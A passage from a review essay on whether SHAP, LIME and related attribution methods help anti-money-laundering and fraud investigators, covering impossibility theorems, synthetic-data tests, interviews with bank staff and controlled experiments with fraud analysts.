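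Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods calculate different things. In their view, a disagreement points to a fault only if both methods use the same baseline, handle absent features the same way and alter the data the same way. They suggest first checking that both explain the same output and divide the data into the same features. For instance, one tool might explain the probability and the other the log-odds.

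This is a fair defence of the methods, so the 41% overlap between LIME and SHAP doesn't show that either is broken. But it doesn't help the investigator much, because the screen rarely identifies which of these quantities it shows.

Agreement between explanation methods is also limited evidence. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is not a quirk of one method, but not as proof that the model has learned something true. In the branch example, all three could agree on the branch. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP also estimate the same kind of quantity, so agreement between those two adds little evidence.

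### Theoretical limits and the replies

Some limits would remain even if the software were perfect. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap between the score and the baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model contains no interactions. They asked whether a user could tell from a feature's share how the score would respond to a small change in that feature from its current value.

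A model with only one feature, cash, shows the difficulty. SHAP's value for cash is then just the customer's score minus the baseline score. These two models give the same value:

| Model | Score at baseline | Score at €40,000 (the customer) | Score at €45,000 | SHAP value for cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.85 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.85 |

Another €5,000 in cash raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B, and the SHAP value can't distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair exists for any two kinds of local behaviour that the user might want to tell apart, provided the model is flexible enough. They express the result as

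specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

When a user tests whether the score responds to a feature, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of finding no response when there is none. Both are worst-case values across all the models in question. No rule for reading the shares can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so they also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. Their version of LIME generated artificial cases close to the real one and did not use the standard software's bins, so a bank's version might not do as well.

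An investigator who finds an innocent reason for the cash might naturally conclude from its SHAP share that the score would have been low without it. The theorem affects that inference, but not SHAP's account of how the customer's score differs from the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering that kind of question by running the model again. If the transfers abroad in the invented alert turn out to be a data error, scoring the customer without them gives 0.35. Finding out whether a feature matters anywhere in a range takes more runs. If each randomly chosen value has a 10% chance of revealing an effect, 50 runs have a 99.5% chance of revealing it. The number of runs grows quickly for combinations of features, and their example with ten features needs about 20,000.

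Their proof assumes a model that can follow sloping lines, as neural networks can, whereas a tree model's score moves in steps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for trees in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it, and SHAP explanations of decision trees are not, in general, informative. They can become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple. For example, an investigator who knew that the bank's model only adds up separate effects could subtract the share for transfers and get the correct new score.

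Features that move together cause another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete (placing every feature above or below every other). The most important feature changed in 68% of the 77 public datasets tested. A bank that retrains its model could therefore see "cash in the last month" replace "cash in the last three months" as the top reason for a customer whose behavior hasn't changed.

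SHAP can also give a share of zero to a feature that matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) works through several such cases. This can happen when a feature's effects cancel out. Suppose cash raises the score by 0.20 when added to the baseline, but lowers it by 0.20 when the transfers are already included. Its average effect is zero, so the screen might leave it out.

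Some papers defend SHAP. *The Attribution Impossibility* presents its result as a problem with relying on a single model, not with SHAP, which correctly computes each model's Shapley values. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the argument for Shapley values, that they are the only explanation with a certain set of properties.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the misleading zeros to v, the function that gives the model's average score for each set of features, and proposes a different v that avoids them. With this change, the Shapley formula itself can stay the same, but the paper concludes that the flaws affect existing SHAP software, which a bank is likely to be running.

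### Tests against known laundering patterns

None of the tests so far can show whether the model's reasons were right about the customer. Researchers can test this with synthetic data, which includes the ground truth that banks lack.

In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to flag laundering transfers in synthetic data from IBM, covering about 5 million transfers among 518,573 accounts. For a sample of flagged transfers, they checked whether each explanation picked out the other transfers in the same scheme.

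The study's main method was GNNExplainer, which looks for the transfers that best preserve the model's prediction when the others are given little or no weight. The study compared it with the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each neighbour counts, and with a random selection of transfers, but did not test SHAP or LIME. The score is the number of transfers in both the explanation and the laundering scheme, divided by the number in either.

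| Pattern | What the money does | GNNExplainer | Attention weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Moves between accounts in no fixed shape | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Fan-in | Many accounts pay one | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays many, which all pay another | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Cycle | Returns to where it started | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Fan-out | One account pays many | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
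| Gather-scatter | Many accounts pay one, which pays many | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Stack | Passes through several layers of accounts | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | | **21.4%** | **10.5%** | **1.0%** |

GNNExplainer did far better than chance, but only about three in ten of the transfers it highlighted belonged to the scheme, so an investigator who followed them all up would spend most of the time on unrelated payments. Each row is based on only five transfers, so the ranking of the patterns is uncertain. The average leaves out an eighth pattern because none of the scheme's other transfers were close enough in the network for the explanation to include them.

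Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap faithfulness, but it depends on the model as well as the explanation method. GNNExplainer's average overlap was only about 12% and 14% with two weaker models. Its explanations could still be faithful if those models had learned less about the schemes. The data also cover transfers among some 20,000 institutions, while a real bank sees mainly the payments its own customers send or receive.

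Pousette and Rosendal tested LIME and SHAP on their simulated accounts. They simulated each account twice, once with laundering and once without, and treated the features that changed most as the true reasons. By their counts for one version of this test, LIME's top ten features included 36 to 42% of the true top ten, and SHAP's included 43 to 48%. Picking ten of the 31 features at random would give 32% on average.

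They considered the result inconclusive, because either the explanations or their list of true reasons could be wrong. The model might also have learned reasons other than those built into the simulation. One detail does count against LIME, which listed features that had not changed at all between the two simulations around 8 or 9% of the time, while SHAP almost never did.

Their study also shows why an explanation can be hard to check. To make LIME and SHAP work with a graph model, they altered each feature for the account and its neighbours together. If an explanation attributes a large share of the score to "incoming transfers", that share could therefore reflect the neighbours' transfers, and an investigator who opened only the flagged account might find nothing unusual.

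GraphSVX gives each neighbouring account its own share of the score, and an investigator can look up those accounts by name. In the hardest dataset, where 1% of all accounts were laundering money, about 40% of the neighbours that raised the score were launderers too, and the proportion was higher among those with the largest shares. Picking neighbours at random would achieve some of that success, because launderers in the simulation trade with each other.

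## What investigators say they need from an explanation

None of the tests so far involved an investigator, but a few researchers have asked bank staff what an explanation should contain. Many of the interviewees were developers, managers or senior specialists, who may not want the same things as the person reviewing the alert.

### Who answers for a closed alert

The two-year project by Gerlings and Constantiou gives the closest view of investigators working with a model. The European bank they studied began building the model in 2018 because its rules raised so many false alerts. Gerlings attended the team's daily meetings, read its emails and chat messages, and held 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021. The interviewees included developers, model validators, investigators, risk staff and the planners who assign alerts. Constantiou, who had not collected the data, then looked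 for patterns an insider might miss.

The bank first used the model to close low-scoring alerts automatically, and later to show investigators a low, medium or high rating. It deliberately kept the first version invisible to investigators. "It doesn't really matter whether investigators understand it or not," a data scientist said, although investigators had often told the team that they would like to understand it better. Investigators were responsible only for the alerts they handled. Developers and data scientists were responsible for the alerts that the model closed, so they were the ones who needed to know how it worked. They had a dashboard of accuracy statistics and data checks, and Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that SHAP could help them examine and improve the model.

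Auditors and case investigators sometimes had to revisit closed alerts. Case investigators wanted a reason in the terms they use in their work. One data scientist said the team had an explanation that was good enough for an audit but "wouldn't be useful for investigators".

Once the bank displayed the rating, investigators became responsible for the decision again, and they now needed an explanation too. "This influences me quite a bit," one said of the rating. Another thought it might help some colleagues but bias others. A planner worried that investigators, who work to tight deadlines, would lose time puzzling over why a score was high. The planners relied on the scores to put the most suspicious alerts first, and one objected strongly when told that an update might remove the scores.

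Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that the explanation people need depends on who is liable for the decision. They recommend that a bank that shows investigators a score either hide it again or add an explanation that relates to the investigators' work, and they name LIME and general feature-importance methods as candidates. They think such an explanation might reduce the bias, but nobody at the bank tried one during the study. It could also have the opposite effect, because an investigator who sees a high rating next to three plausible features may become more certain that the rating is right.

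Much of the information investigators look for is also missing from the model's inputs. One investigator described checking where a customer lived and shopped, and assumed that the model used only transactions. An attribution can't include a fact that isn't one of the model's features.

Gerlings and Constantiou found no distrust of the model among investigators or planners at this bank, who welcomed the lighter workload. The investigators wanted to know what the score meant. These findings don't support the common argument among researchers that explanations are needed to overcome distrust. However, the evidence comes from a single bank, and only some of the 23 interviews were with investigators.

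### SHAP on the screen at a Dutch bank

By 2021, at least one large Dutch bank was giving SHAP output to its investigators. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of three banks and two supervisory authorities. The 13 online interviews, each with two to four people and lasting 60 to 90 minutes, covered consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. Two of the banks discussed money laundering.

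One of these two banks used a model to flag payments in correspondent banking, where a bank handles payments for other banks. The investigator who checked a flagged payment also received the features that had contributed most to the flag, computed with SHAP. The other bank ran several models alongside its rules. One filtered out likely false alerts, another scored customers for suspicion, and a third looked for unusual behaviour. Its investigators also saw the most relevant features and used many other sources to verify the alert. Both banks considered the investigator the most important audience for an explanation.

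Banks don't treat all their staff this way. One bank in the study used a model to rate mortgage applications with traffic-light colours, and it withheld the details from the employees who used the model so that they couldn't manipulate the ratings.

Interviewees said that both banks and supervisors would have to stop thinking about alerts in terms of fixed thresholds and get used to probabilities. The banks trained their investigators to work with model output, which Kuiper and colleagues consider a form of explainability in itself. This seems right, since someone could easily misread "+0.45" as a probability.

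However, the bank employees in these interviews were developers, model owners, or compliance and risk officers who had built or oversaw the models. Their answers show that banks gave investigators SHAP output and considered it important, but not what the investigators thought of it. One bank reported fewer false alerts and fewer missed cases than with its old system, but it credited the models, not the explanations.

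Bunq, a Dutch online bank, has also used SHAP to help its staff understand the results of its monitoring models, according to *Deeploy*, a case study about the bank and the software company Deeploy. This is further evidence that banks use SHAP, but a company's account of its own product is weak evidence of how well the product works.

### One model, several audiences

Kuiper and colleagues also showed banks and supervisors a list of ten kinds of information that an explanation might include, such as the reasons for a particular outcome, the data used to train the model, its accuracy, and the people accountable for it. They asked which of these mattered to a supervisor. For money laundering, the supervisors chose all ten. One bank chose only four and left out the reasons for a particular outcome. The other chose nine and considered the tenth partly important.

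The real gap may be smaller, because the interviewees from the bank may have known the regulations less well than the supervisors did. The supervisor responsible for money-laundering controls had no fixed definition of a sufficient explanation and judged each system in its context, but it expected a bank to be able to explain the system to its own staff and to the supervisor.

The Dutch Banking Association set out in 2026 what each audience might need:

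| Audience | Purpose of the explanation | What the bank could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Understand why the model raised an alert, so that they can analyse the possible risk | A general description of the model, detailed explanations of individual alerts, work instructions |
| Risk owners and model owners | Show how the model reduces laundering risk, and when it does and doesn't raise alerts | Detailed description of what the model does, explanations of the whole model and of individual alerts, monitoring of the live model |
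| Compliance staff | Check that the model follows policy and meets its design requirements | Detailed description of what the model does, analysis of the risks it leaves uncovered, explanations of the whole model, monitoring of the live model |
| Developers, model validators and supervisors | Understand the model, its code and its expected behaviour | Technical documentation, explanations of the whole model and of individual alerts, monitoring of the live model, production code |

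A SHAP or LIME list for one customer provides only a small part of what investigators, model validators and compliance staff need to know. In the earlier example, the branch where a restaurant owner's account was held raised the owner's score by 0.50. The investigator needs to know that nothing in the owner's transactions accounts for that increase. A model validator needs to know that the branch raises the score of every customer there, which takes explanations for many customers or a test of the whole model. Compliance staff might ask whether the bank's policy allows the model to use the branch, and whether the model overlooks launderers at other branches. The list would help the investigator, but it would give the validator and the compliance staff little more than a hint.

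The table reflects the banks' view, and its last row may leave out some of what supervisors need. Supervisors who spoke to Kuiper and colleagues also wanted to know who was accountable for a system and how the bank handled feedback on it, and technical documentation might not cover these points.

The Dutch Banking Association also warns that investigators may misunderstand poorly designed features or feel overwhelmed by them. Few investigators would know what to do with "standard deviation of cash deposits". Some banks therefore group related features under a plainer heading, such as "abnormal cash patterns over the last three months". With SHAP, a bank can add up the shares of the features in each group without changing the total.

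But grouping can hide features that push the score in opposite directions. If the size of the deposits adds 0.30 to the score and their regular timing subtracts 0.25, the investigator sees only +0.05 for cash. The regular timing might have been the best evidence that the money was a shop's weekly takings, so investigators should at least be able to open the group and see what is in it.

### Explanations for auditors and for uncertain reviewers

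People who say that explanations matter may be thinking mainly of the auditor. *Enhancing Transaction Monitoring Controls to Detect Money Laundering Using Machine Learning* (Oztas, 2024) reports interviews with eight specialists recruited through LinkedIn, all with at least nine years' experience of transaction monitoring. In online sessions of about an hour, they rated the importance of five properties of a monitoring system from 1 to 10. Explainability, the system's ability to explain why it flagged a transaction, had the highest average, 9.1. Scalability averaged 8.2, flexibility 7.6 and detection speed below 6.

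The specialists mostly justified the high rating by pointing to regulators and auditors. One said that a bank has to be able to explain its method if "any regulatory or audit issues" come up. Good documentation might meet that need without a bar chart on the investigator's screen. Accuracy was not one of the five properties rated, so the ratings can't show how much accuracy the specialists would give up for a clearer explanation. *Transaction monitoring in anti-money laundering* (Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2024) reports the same eight interviews, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

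One specialist complained about the explanations that investigators give the bank. Investigators who closed an alert picked one of five reasons from a drop-down list, and the specialist said that nobody could learn anything from the result. Other specialists told Oztas that investigators' findings should be used to improve detection. If investigators could mark which of the model's reasons for an alert turned out to be harmless, developers would learn more than they could from a closed status and a stock phrase.

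How much explanation people want may also depend on how sure they are. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Anti-Money Laundering with Explainable AI (XAI) Visualization*, Nguyen (2025) had ten participants write short rules for labelling synthetic laundering data, some with help from a language model. Those with help finished faster and found the tool easier to use. Participants who felt unsure wanted to know more about the model's reasoning, while some who had formed their own view found its rules simplistic or less useful.

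Writing labelling rules is a different task from reviewing alerts, and the tool didn't involve SHAP or LIME. Still, a new investigator facing an unfamiliar scheme would plausibly want more explanation than a colleague who has seen many cases of structuring.

### Security analysts shown SHAP and LIME

None of these interviews recorded how investigators reacted to a particular SHAP or LIME list. *Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) recorded such reactions from ten people who worked in or supported a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computer network for attacks. The work resembles a money-laundering investigation in that software raises an alert, and an analyst examines it and closes or escalates it. Analysts are also used to written rules and may get only a number when the alert comes from a machine-learning model.

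Eriksson and Grov trained a simple neural network on public data to recognise reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for weak points. They showed the participants a conventional alert, from a rule triggered by more than 50 connection requests from one address within a second, and a similar alert from the neural network. They presented the neural network's alert without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. Each explanation listed the three features with the highest scores. The participants also got a summary of the training data and a text on how the features might have influenced the result.

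Most participants were used to rule-based alerts and found them easy to understand, but the attributions gave them some new ideas. One participant said that SHAP and LIME showed features "I never would have thought of checking", and that starting with the most important ones sped up the work. But overall, the participants didn't think either rule-based or machine-learning alerts were faster to analyze. They also thought the machine-learning alerts took more knowledge and analytical skill.

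Many analysts wanted to understand the model better than SHAP and LIME allowed, although the researchers had expected them to want fewer details, translated into familiar terms. Participants also considered the model's past performance relevant, just as an investigator might want to know how often a bank's alerts of a certain kind had led to a SAR.

Respondents said a good alert should above all be something they could act on. They wanted to know what had triggered it, how colleagues had handled earlier alerts of the same type, and which systems were involved. They also wanted an example to compare it with. A money-laundering investigator might similarly want the customer's earlier alerts, what the bank knows about the business, and a past case with the same pattern, none of which SHAP or LIME provides.

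The comparison has limits. All ten participants came from the same organisation and saw only one type of attack, which can take place within seconds, while a money-laundering review may cover months. They also discussed a prepared example, with no queue of alerts to clear. Even so, their responses are more direct evidence about reactions to SHAP and LIME than the bank interviews provide.

### Attributions as a guide to attention

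The argument for showing investigators attributions is that it helps them decide where to look first. An investigator may open an account with hundreds of transactions and a score that depends on dozens of features. Without an attribution, a model's alert may give the investigator no starting point.

An attribution doesn't have to be exact to help an investigator plan a search. Whether the share for cash is 0.45 or 0.40 matters little if the investigator will read the cash deposits anyway and judge them independently. If one of the top three features turns out to be irrelevant, the investigator has lost a few minutes. Many technical objections to SHAP and LIME concern what a user can infer from the numbers, and they matter less if the investigator uses the list of features only for planning.

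*Sonora* (Batista and de Castro, 2025) describes a system designed along these lines for a Brazilian bank and insurer. The system, trained on alerts that investigators had already reported or dismissed, recommends reporting or dismissing each new alert and shows the three features that contributed most. The full list stays available for audits. In the paper's example, the model recommends a report because of a high transaction amount (+45.2%), a low reported income (+28.9%) and an investment fund product (+15.1%).

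An investigator could act on that list straight away. A large transaction by someone with a low income is suspicious only if the income on file is correct, so the investigator would first check when the bank last updated it. Specialists told Oztas that customer information is often out of date. If this customer had changed jobs and now earned five times as much, the investigator would have found an innocent explanation for the transaction and an error in the bank's data.

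This kind of help could matter a lot because the model flags many harmless alerts. Batista and de Castro set a low threshold to avoid missing suspicious customers. On test data, the model caught 97% of the alerts that investigators had reported, but investigators had dismissed 64% of the alerts it flagged. An investigator would have to clear almost two alerts for every one worth reporting. Batista and de Castro did not test whether the explanations made this faster.

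Attributions can also show investigators when a model gives weight to something odd, such as the restaurant owner's branch, so that they can tell the developers. They couldn't see this from a bare score, which is often the realistic alternative. At the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, investigators were already influenced by a rating they couldn't interpret. A list of features would at least give them something to check and disagree with.

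But directing investigators' attention to one part of an alert may make them look less closely at the rest. An investigator who starts with the cash deposits and finds a good explanation for them may close the alert without noticing where the money went next.

The format of an explanation also matters. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a study of a system for finding accounts that move money for criminals, staff found written summaries less taxing than raw SHAP charts. This supports presenting the information differently, but it isn't evidence against using attributions to choose what goes into the summary.

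### What stated preferences cannot show

Investigators can reliably say which terms confuse them and what information they had to look up elsewhere, but they are much less able to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. On the simulated accounts that Pousette and Rosendal studied, LIME and SHAP often gave different reasons for the same score. An investigator might find either list of reasons sensible if shown it alone.

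Impressions of speed are also weak evidence. In the study by Eriksson and Grov, one participant expected to work faster with attributions, but the group saw no advantage in analysis time. Nobody timed them, so either view could be right. In a bank, investigators could lose any time saved at the start of a review if they then have to work out what a feature means or explain it in the case file.

People also can't easily tell whether an explanation improves their decisions. The investigator who admitted to being influenced by the rating couldn't know whether it led to more or fewer correct decisions. Banks seldom find out whether a customer was laundering money, so investigators have little chance to correct a false impression through experience. They would probably rate an explanation highly if it made them feel more confident, even if it made them worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

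Testing whether attributions help investigators would take an experiment in which some investigators see only the model's score and others see the score with an attribution. Both groups would review the same alerts, including some that the model gets wrong, and the researchers would measure time and accuracy instead of asking investigators about them. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems* (2025) offers a conceptual framework linking trust, decision fatigue and explainability in money-laundering reviews. Fatigue would be worth including in the experiment, because an investigator on the fortieth alert of the day may use an explanation differently from someone discussing a single example in an interview.

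## Whether attributions improve decisions in controlled experiments

The best evidence on whether SHAP and LIME improve decisions comes from three experiments with students and card-fraud analysts, run between 2019 and 2024. The tasks became steadily more realistic, from students judging simplified alerts in the earliest experiment to professional fraud analysts reviewing real payments, with fraud occurring at its usual rate, in the latest.

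### Students judging simplified alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested 159 people, mostly students. Participants decided whether a model had been right to flag each case. They always saw the case's features and the model's score, and for some cases they also saw a SHAP chart. Any difference in their answers would come from the chart.

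In the first of two experiments, a model used five features from census data to flag people as earning more than $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates judged whether the flags were correct. Each student judged ten people twice, first without SHAP and then with it. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.35, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about a third of the time if SHAP had no effect).

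A non-significant result can mean that there was too little data. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The data ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. In a separate round, the students rated their mental effort at 4.8 on a nine-point scale with SHAP and 4.7 without it.

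The study's design may have made any difference harder to detect. The students saw the chart only after they had answered each question once, and people tend to stick with an answer they have just given. The chart also had only five features to highlight.

The second experiment avoided the repeated questions and used 13 features. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged a model's predictions about whether secondary-school pupils would pass mathematics. Each participant saw some cases with SHAP and others without it. Again, SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. The timing data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so the experiment couldn't show whether SHAP saved time. The finding of equivalent accuracy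 therefore comes only from the income data.

Weerts and colleagues found that SHAP did change which facts participants cited in five of the 14 cases. In one case, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw the SHAP chart. In one of the five, more participants mentioned paid mathematics lessons with SHAP, even though the lessons had a SHAP value of only −0.01. The largest values in this dataset were around 0.07 to 0.11.

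They found no fact that people used without SHAP but stopped using once they saw the chart. This is some evidence that attributions don't narrow a reviewer's attention, but one of 13 facts is much harder to overlook than one transfer in months of account history.

In written reflections on the first experiment, groups of students said they used SHAP as its supporters hope. They took sensible-looking reasons as a sign that the prediction was right and discounted the score when the reasons looked odd. This didn't lead to noticeably more correct answers, possibly because wrong predictions can also come with sensible-looking reasons.

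### Fraud analysts reviewing real payments

Jesus and colleagues compared the lists that LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter produce and tested whether those lists helped professionals. They recruited three fraud analysts experienced with an online retailer's fraud system. The analysts accepted or declined real payments from November 2019, and the researchers already knew which ones were fraudulent. All the payments had scores in the middle range, where the model was least certain, and the researchers selected them so that half were fraudulent.

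The analysts worked first with only the payment data, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation listing six features.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 s |
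| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 s |

Jesus and colleagues counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.10, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. By that standard, adding the score made the analysts less accurate (p = 0.08) and faster (p < 0.01). The analysts were also significantly faster with each explanation than with the payment data alone. But no explanation significantly changed their accuracy compared with the data alone or the score alone, or their time compared with the score alone.

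Analysts' accuracy rose from 51% with the model's score to between 57% and 60% with explanations. The rise could be chance, or it could be a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm, since Jesus and colleagues chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 points. Even if the benefit was real, the explanations only made up for most of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, because analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model.

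The analysts also agreed with each other more when they had LIME. On a small set of payments that all three reviewed, pairs agreed 85% of the time on average with LIME, 64% with SHAP and 63% with the score alone. A bank might welcome this consistency, but LIME's repetitive lists could also lead analysts to make the same mistakes.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a new test with the same retailer and the same three analysts. This time, about 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate among payments sent for review. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They reviewed 500 payments with each version of the screen, none of which they had seen before.

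Accuracy is a poor measure at this rate of fraud. An analyst who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts did in any arm, but would catch no fraud. Accuracy also gives a $10 mistake the same weight as a $1,000 one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

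dollar regret = ( (β + δλ) × R + α × M ) / ( (1 + λ) × L )

R is the total value of the legitimate payments the analysts declined, M is the total value of the frauds they approved, and L is the total value of all legitimate payments. The other letters are settings. λ is the future business the retailer expects from a customer, as a multiple of the current payment. β is the chance that a customer gives up on the purchase after the retailer declines the payment, δ is the chance that the customer never comes back, and α is the cost of each dollar of missed fraud.

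*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), the longer preprint of the study, explains that the team based the settings on the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts. They set λ to 3, β to 0.5 and δ to 0.1, and a missed fraud cost three times its value. Under these settings, declining a legitimate $100 payment costs $80, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

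Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. If the analyst declines ten legitimate payments and approves eight frauds, the retailer loses $3,200 of a possible $34,000, so dollar regret is 9.4%. A second analyst declines 18 legitimate payments and catches every fraud. Both analysts are 82% accurate, but the second analyst's dollar regret is 4.2%.

These were the results:

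| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s |
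| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s |

The score made the analysts faster (p = 0.0001) and more accurate (p = 0.03), but didn't significantly change dollar regret. It mostly reduced the cheaper kind of mistake, declining legitimate payments. Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve dollar regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy and the worst dollar regret, though these differences could be due to chance.

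The analysts also took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01) and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). LIME added about six seconds, which was not statistically significant.

These times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, to cover the senior colleague's work. The analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with TreeSHAP and 2.2% with the score alone, so the penalty accounts for about six of the 16 seconds. It also accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved compared with the data alone. The score therefore saved time mainly because the analysts escalated fewer payments, as they spent only slightly less time on each review.

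### Placebo explanations

Two arms tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. In one, the six features were chosen at random from the model's inputs. In the other, they were facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, the last two digits of the internet address, or whether the amount contained a 4. These placebo explanations looked like the real ones, with red and green marking which way each feature supposedly pushed the score.

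The analysts did about as well with the placebos as with TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME. Dollar regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% for the real explanations. The analysts could tell that something was wrong, because they rated the quality of the information on the placebo screens much lower. But they didn't escalate more payments, even though people who feel poorly informed might be expected to.

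Experts decided no better with the real explanations than with the score alone, so there was no gain to divide between the explanations' content and a reminder to look more carefully, which the placebos were meant to separate. The placebo results mainly show that a screen can look helpful or unhelpful to an expert without changing the quality of their decisions.

### The drop in fraud caught

The most worrying result is that analysts caught about 39% of fraud with the real explanations, down from 49% with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that this difference was not significant. Each arm included only about 75 frauds, so the fall with TreeSHAP amounts to roughly 28 frauds caught instead of 36. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from 27 percentage points worse to 5 points better.

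However, the share was lower in all five arms with explanations, including the placebos. Analysts caught 49% of frauds across the two arms without explanations and 37% across the five arms with them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty. That calculation treats every decision as independent, and the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves some suspicion, but the drop may well be real.

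If so, SHAP and LIME are unlikely to be the specific cause, because the lowest figure came from the irrelevant features. Any panel of reasons might distract analysts from the payment. The analysts also declined fewer payments with explanations than with the score alone, and someone who approves more payments will generally miss more fraud. Alternatively, their habits may have changed during the experiment, since every arm with an explanation came after the arms without one.

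### What the analysts did with the explanations

In interviews after the experiment, one of the three analysts reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, which made the reviews much faster. Another carefully checked each explanation against the payment data and expected to work faster after coming to trust the explanations. The third said that explanations could point to data worth a closer look, but only if they consistently matched what the analyst already knew.

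Amarasinghe and colleagues thought that some analysts had checked the listed features more thoroughly than they would in their normal work, which may partly explain the slowdown. One analyst also found the experiment much less stressful than real reviews because there were fewer payments to get through. Analysts with a longer queue might have skipped the explanations, losing less time but gaining nothing from them.

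The analysts asked for reasons they could easily check against the data, and for information on how accurate similar explanations had been. They also wanted to know whether the reasons agreed with how their team usually decided. One suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that everything important was in one window. In the experiment, the explanation sat below the transaction details, so it added to what the analysts had to read.

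### Why the fraud studies disagree

In both fraud studies, analysts were slowest with the payment data alone and faster once they had the model's score. In the 2021 study, the score lowered accuracy by 11 points, and explanations seemed to recover most of the loss. But in the 2024 study, the score raised accuracy by almost six points, and explanations made no further difference.

Neither Jesus and colleagues nor Amarasinghe and colleagues found a significant benefit from adding explanations to the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study found that explanations significantly increased accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase was not significant. The two groups disagree about the score itself.

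Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the share of fraud accounted for much of the difference. Analysts who are used to seeing about 15% fraud expect most payments to be legitimate, so they will approve too many if half are fraudulent. This could explain why analysts caught no more than 36% of the fraud in any arm of the 2021 study. But the same expectation would have affected every arm, so it doesn't explain why accuracy was lowest when analysts saw only the score.

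The share of fraud affects measured accuracy, but this doesn't reconcile the studies either. If half the payments had been fraudulent and the analysts had decided as well as they did in 2024, they would have been right about 69% of the time with the score and 64% with TreeSHAP. Explanations would then have appeared to reduce accuracy, the opposite of the 2021 pattern.

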